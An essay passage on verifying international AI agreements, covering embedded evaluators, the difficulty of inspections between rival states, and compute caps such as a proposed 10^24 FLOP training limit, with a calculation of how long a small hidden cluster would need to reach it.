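Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the main way to check a company's promises, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. To check that a company observes a waiting period, evaluators could examine records of which model each research task used and interview staff about unrecorded work. METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company can allow such scrutiny, although Anthropic's redactions meant the public still had to rely on METR's judgement.

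This would be much harder between rival states. China is unlikely to give American evaluators an employee's access to DeepSeek, and the United States would hesitate to let Chinese evaluators into OpenAI. Outsiders can see a data centre's buildings and power lines, but these look the same whether the chips inside are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Methods for locating chips don't show how the chips are used either.

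States could more easily check limits on computing power. Lifland prefers caps on the computation that companies use for AI research, though inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary business use. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft list, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

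That second limit looks very strict, but it leaves a wide margin for cheating. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16 bits per number. If training uses 40% of that, they would need

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the forbidden level. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore pose little danger under present methods, and inspectors could concentrate on larger ones. As training methods improve, however, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computation, so the states would have to keep lowering both limits and monitoring more chips.
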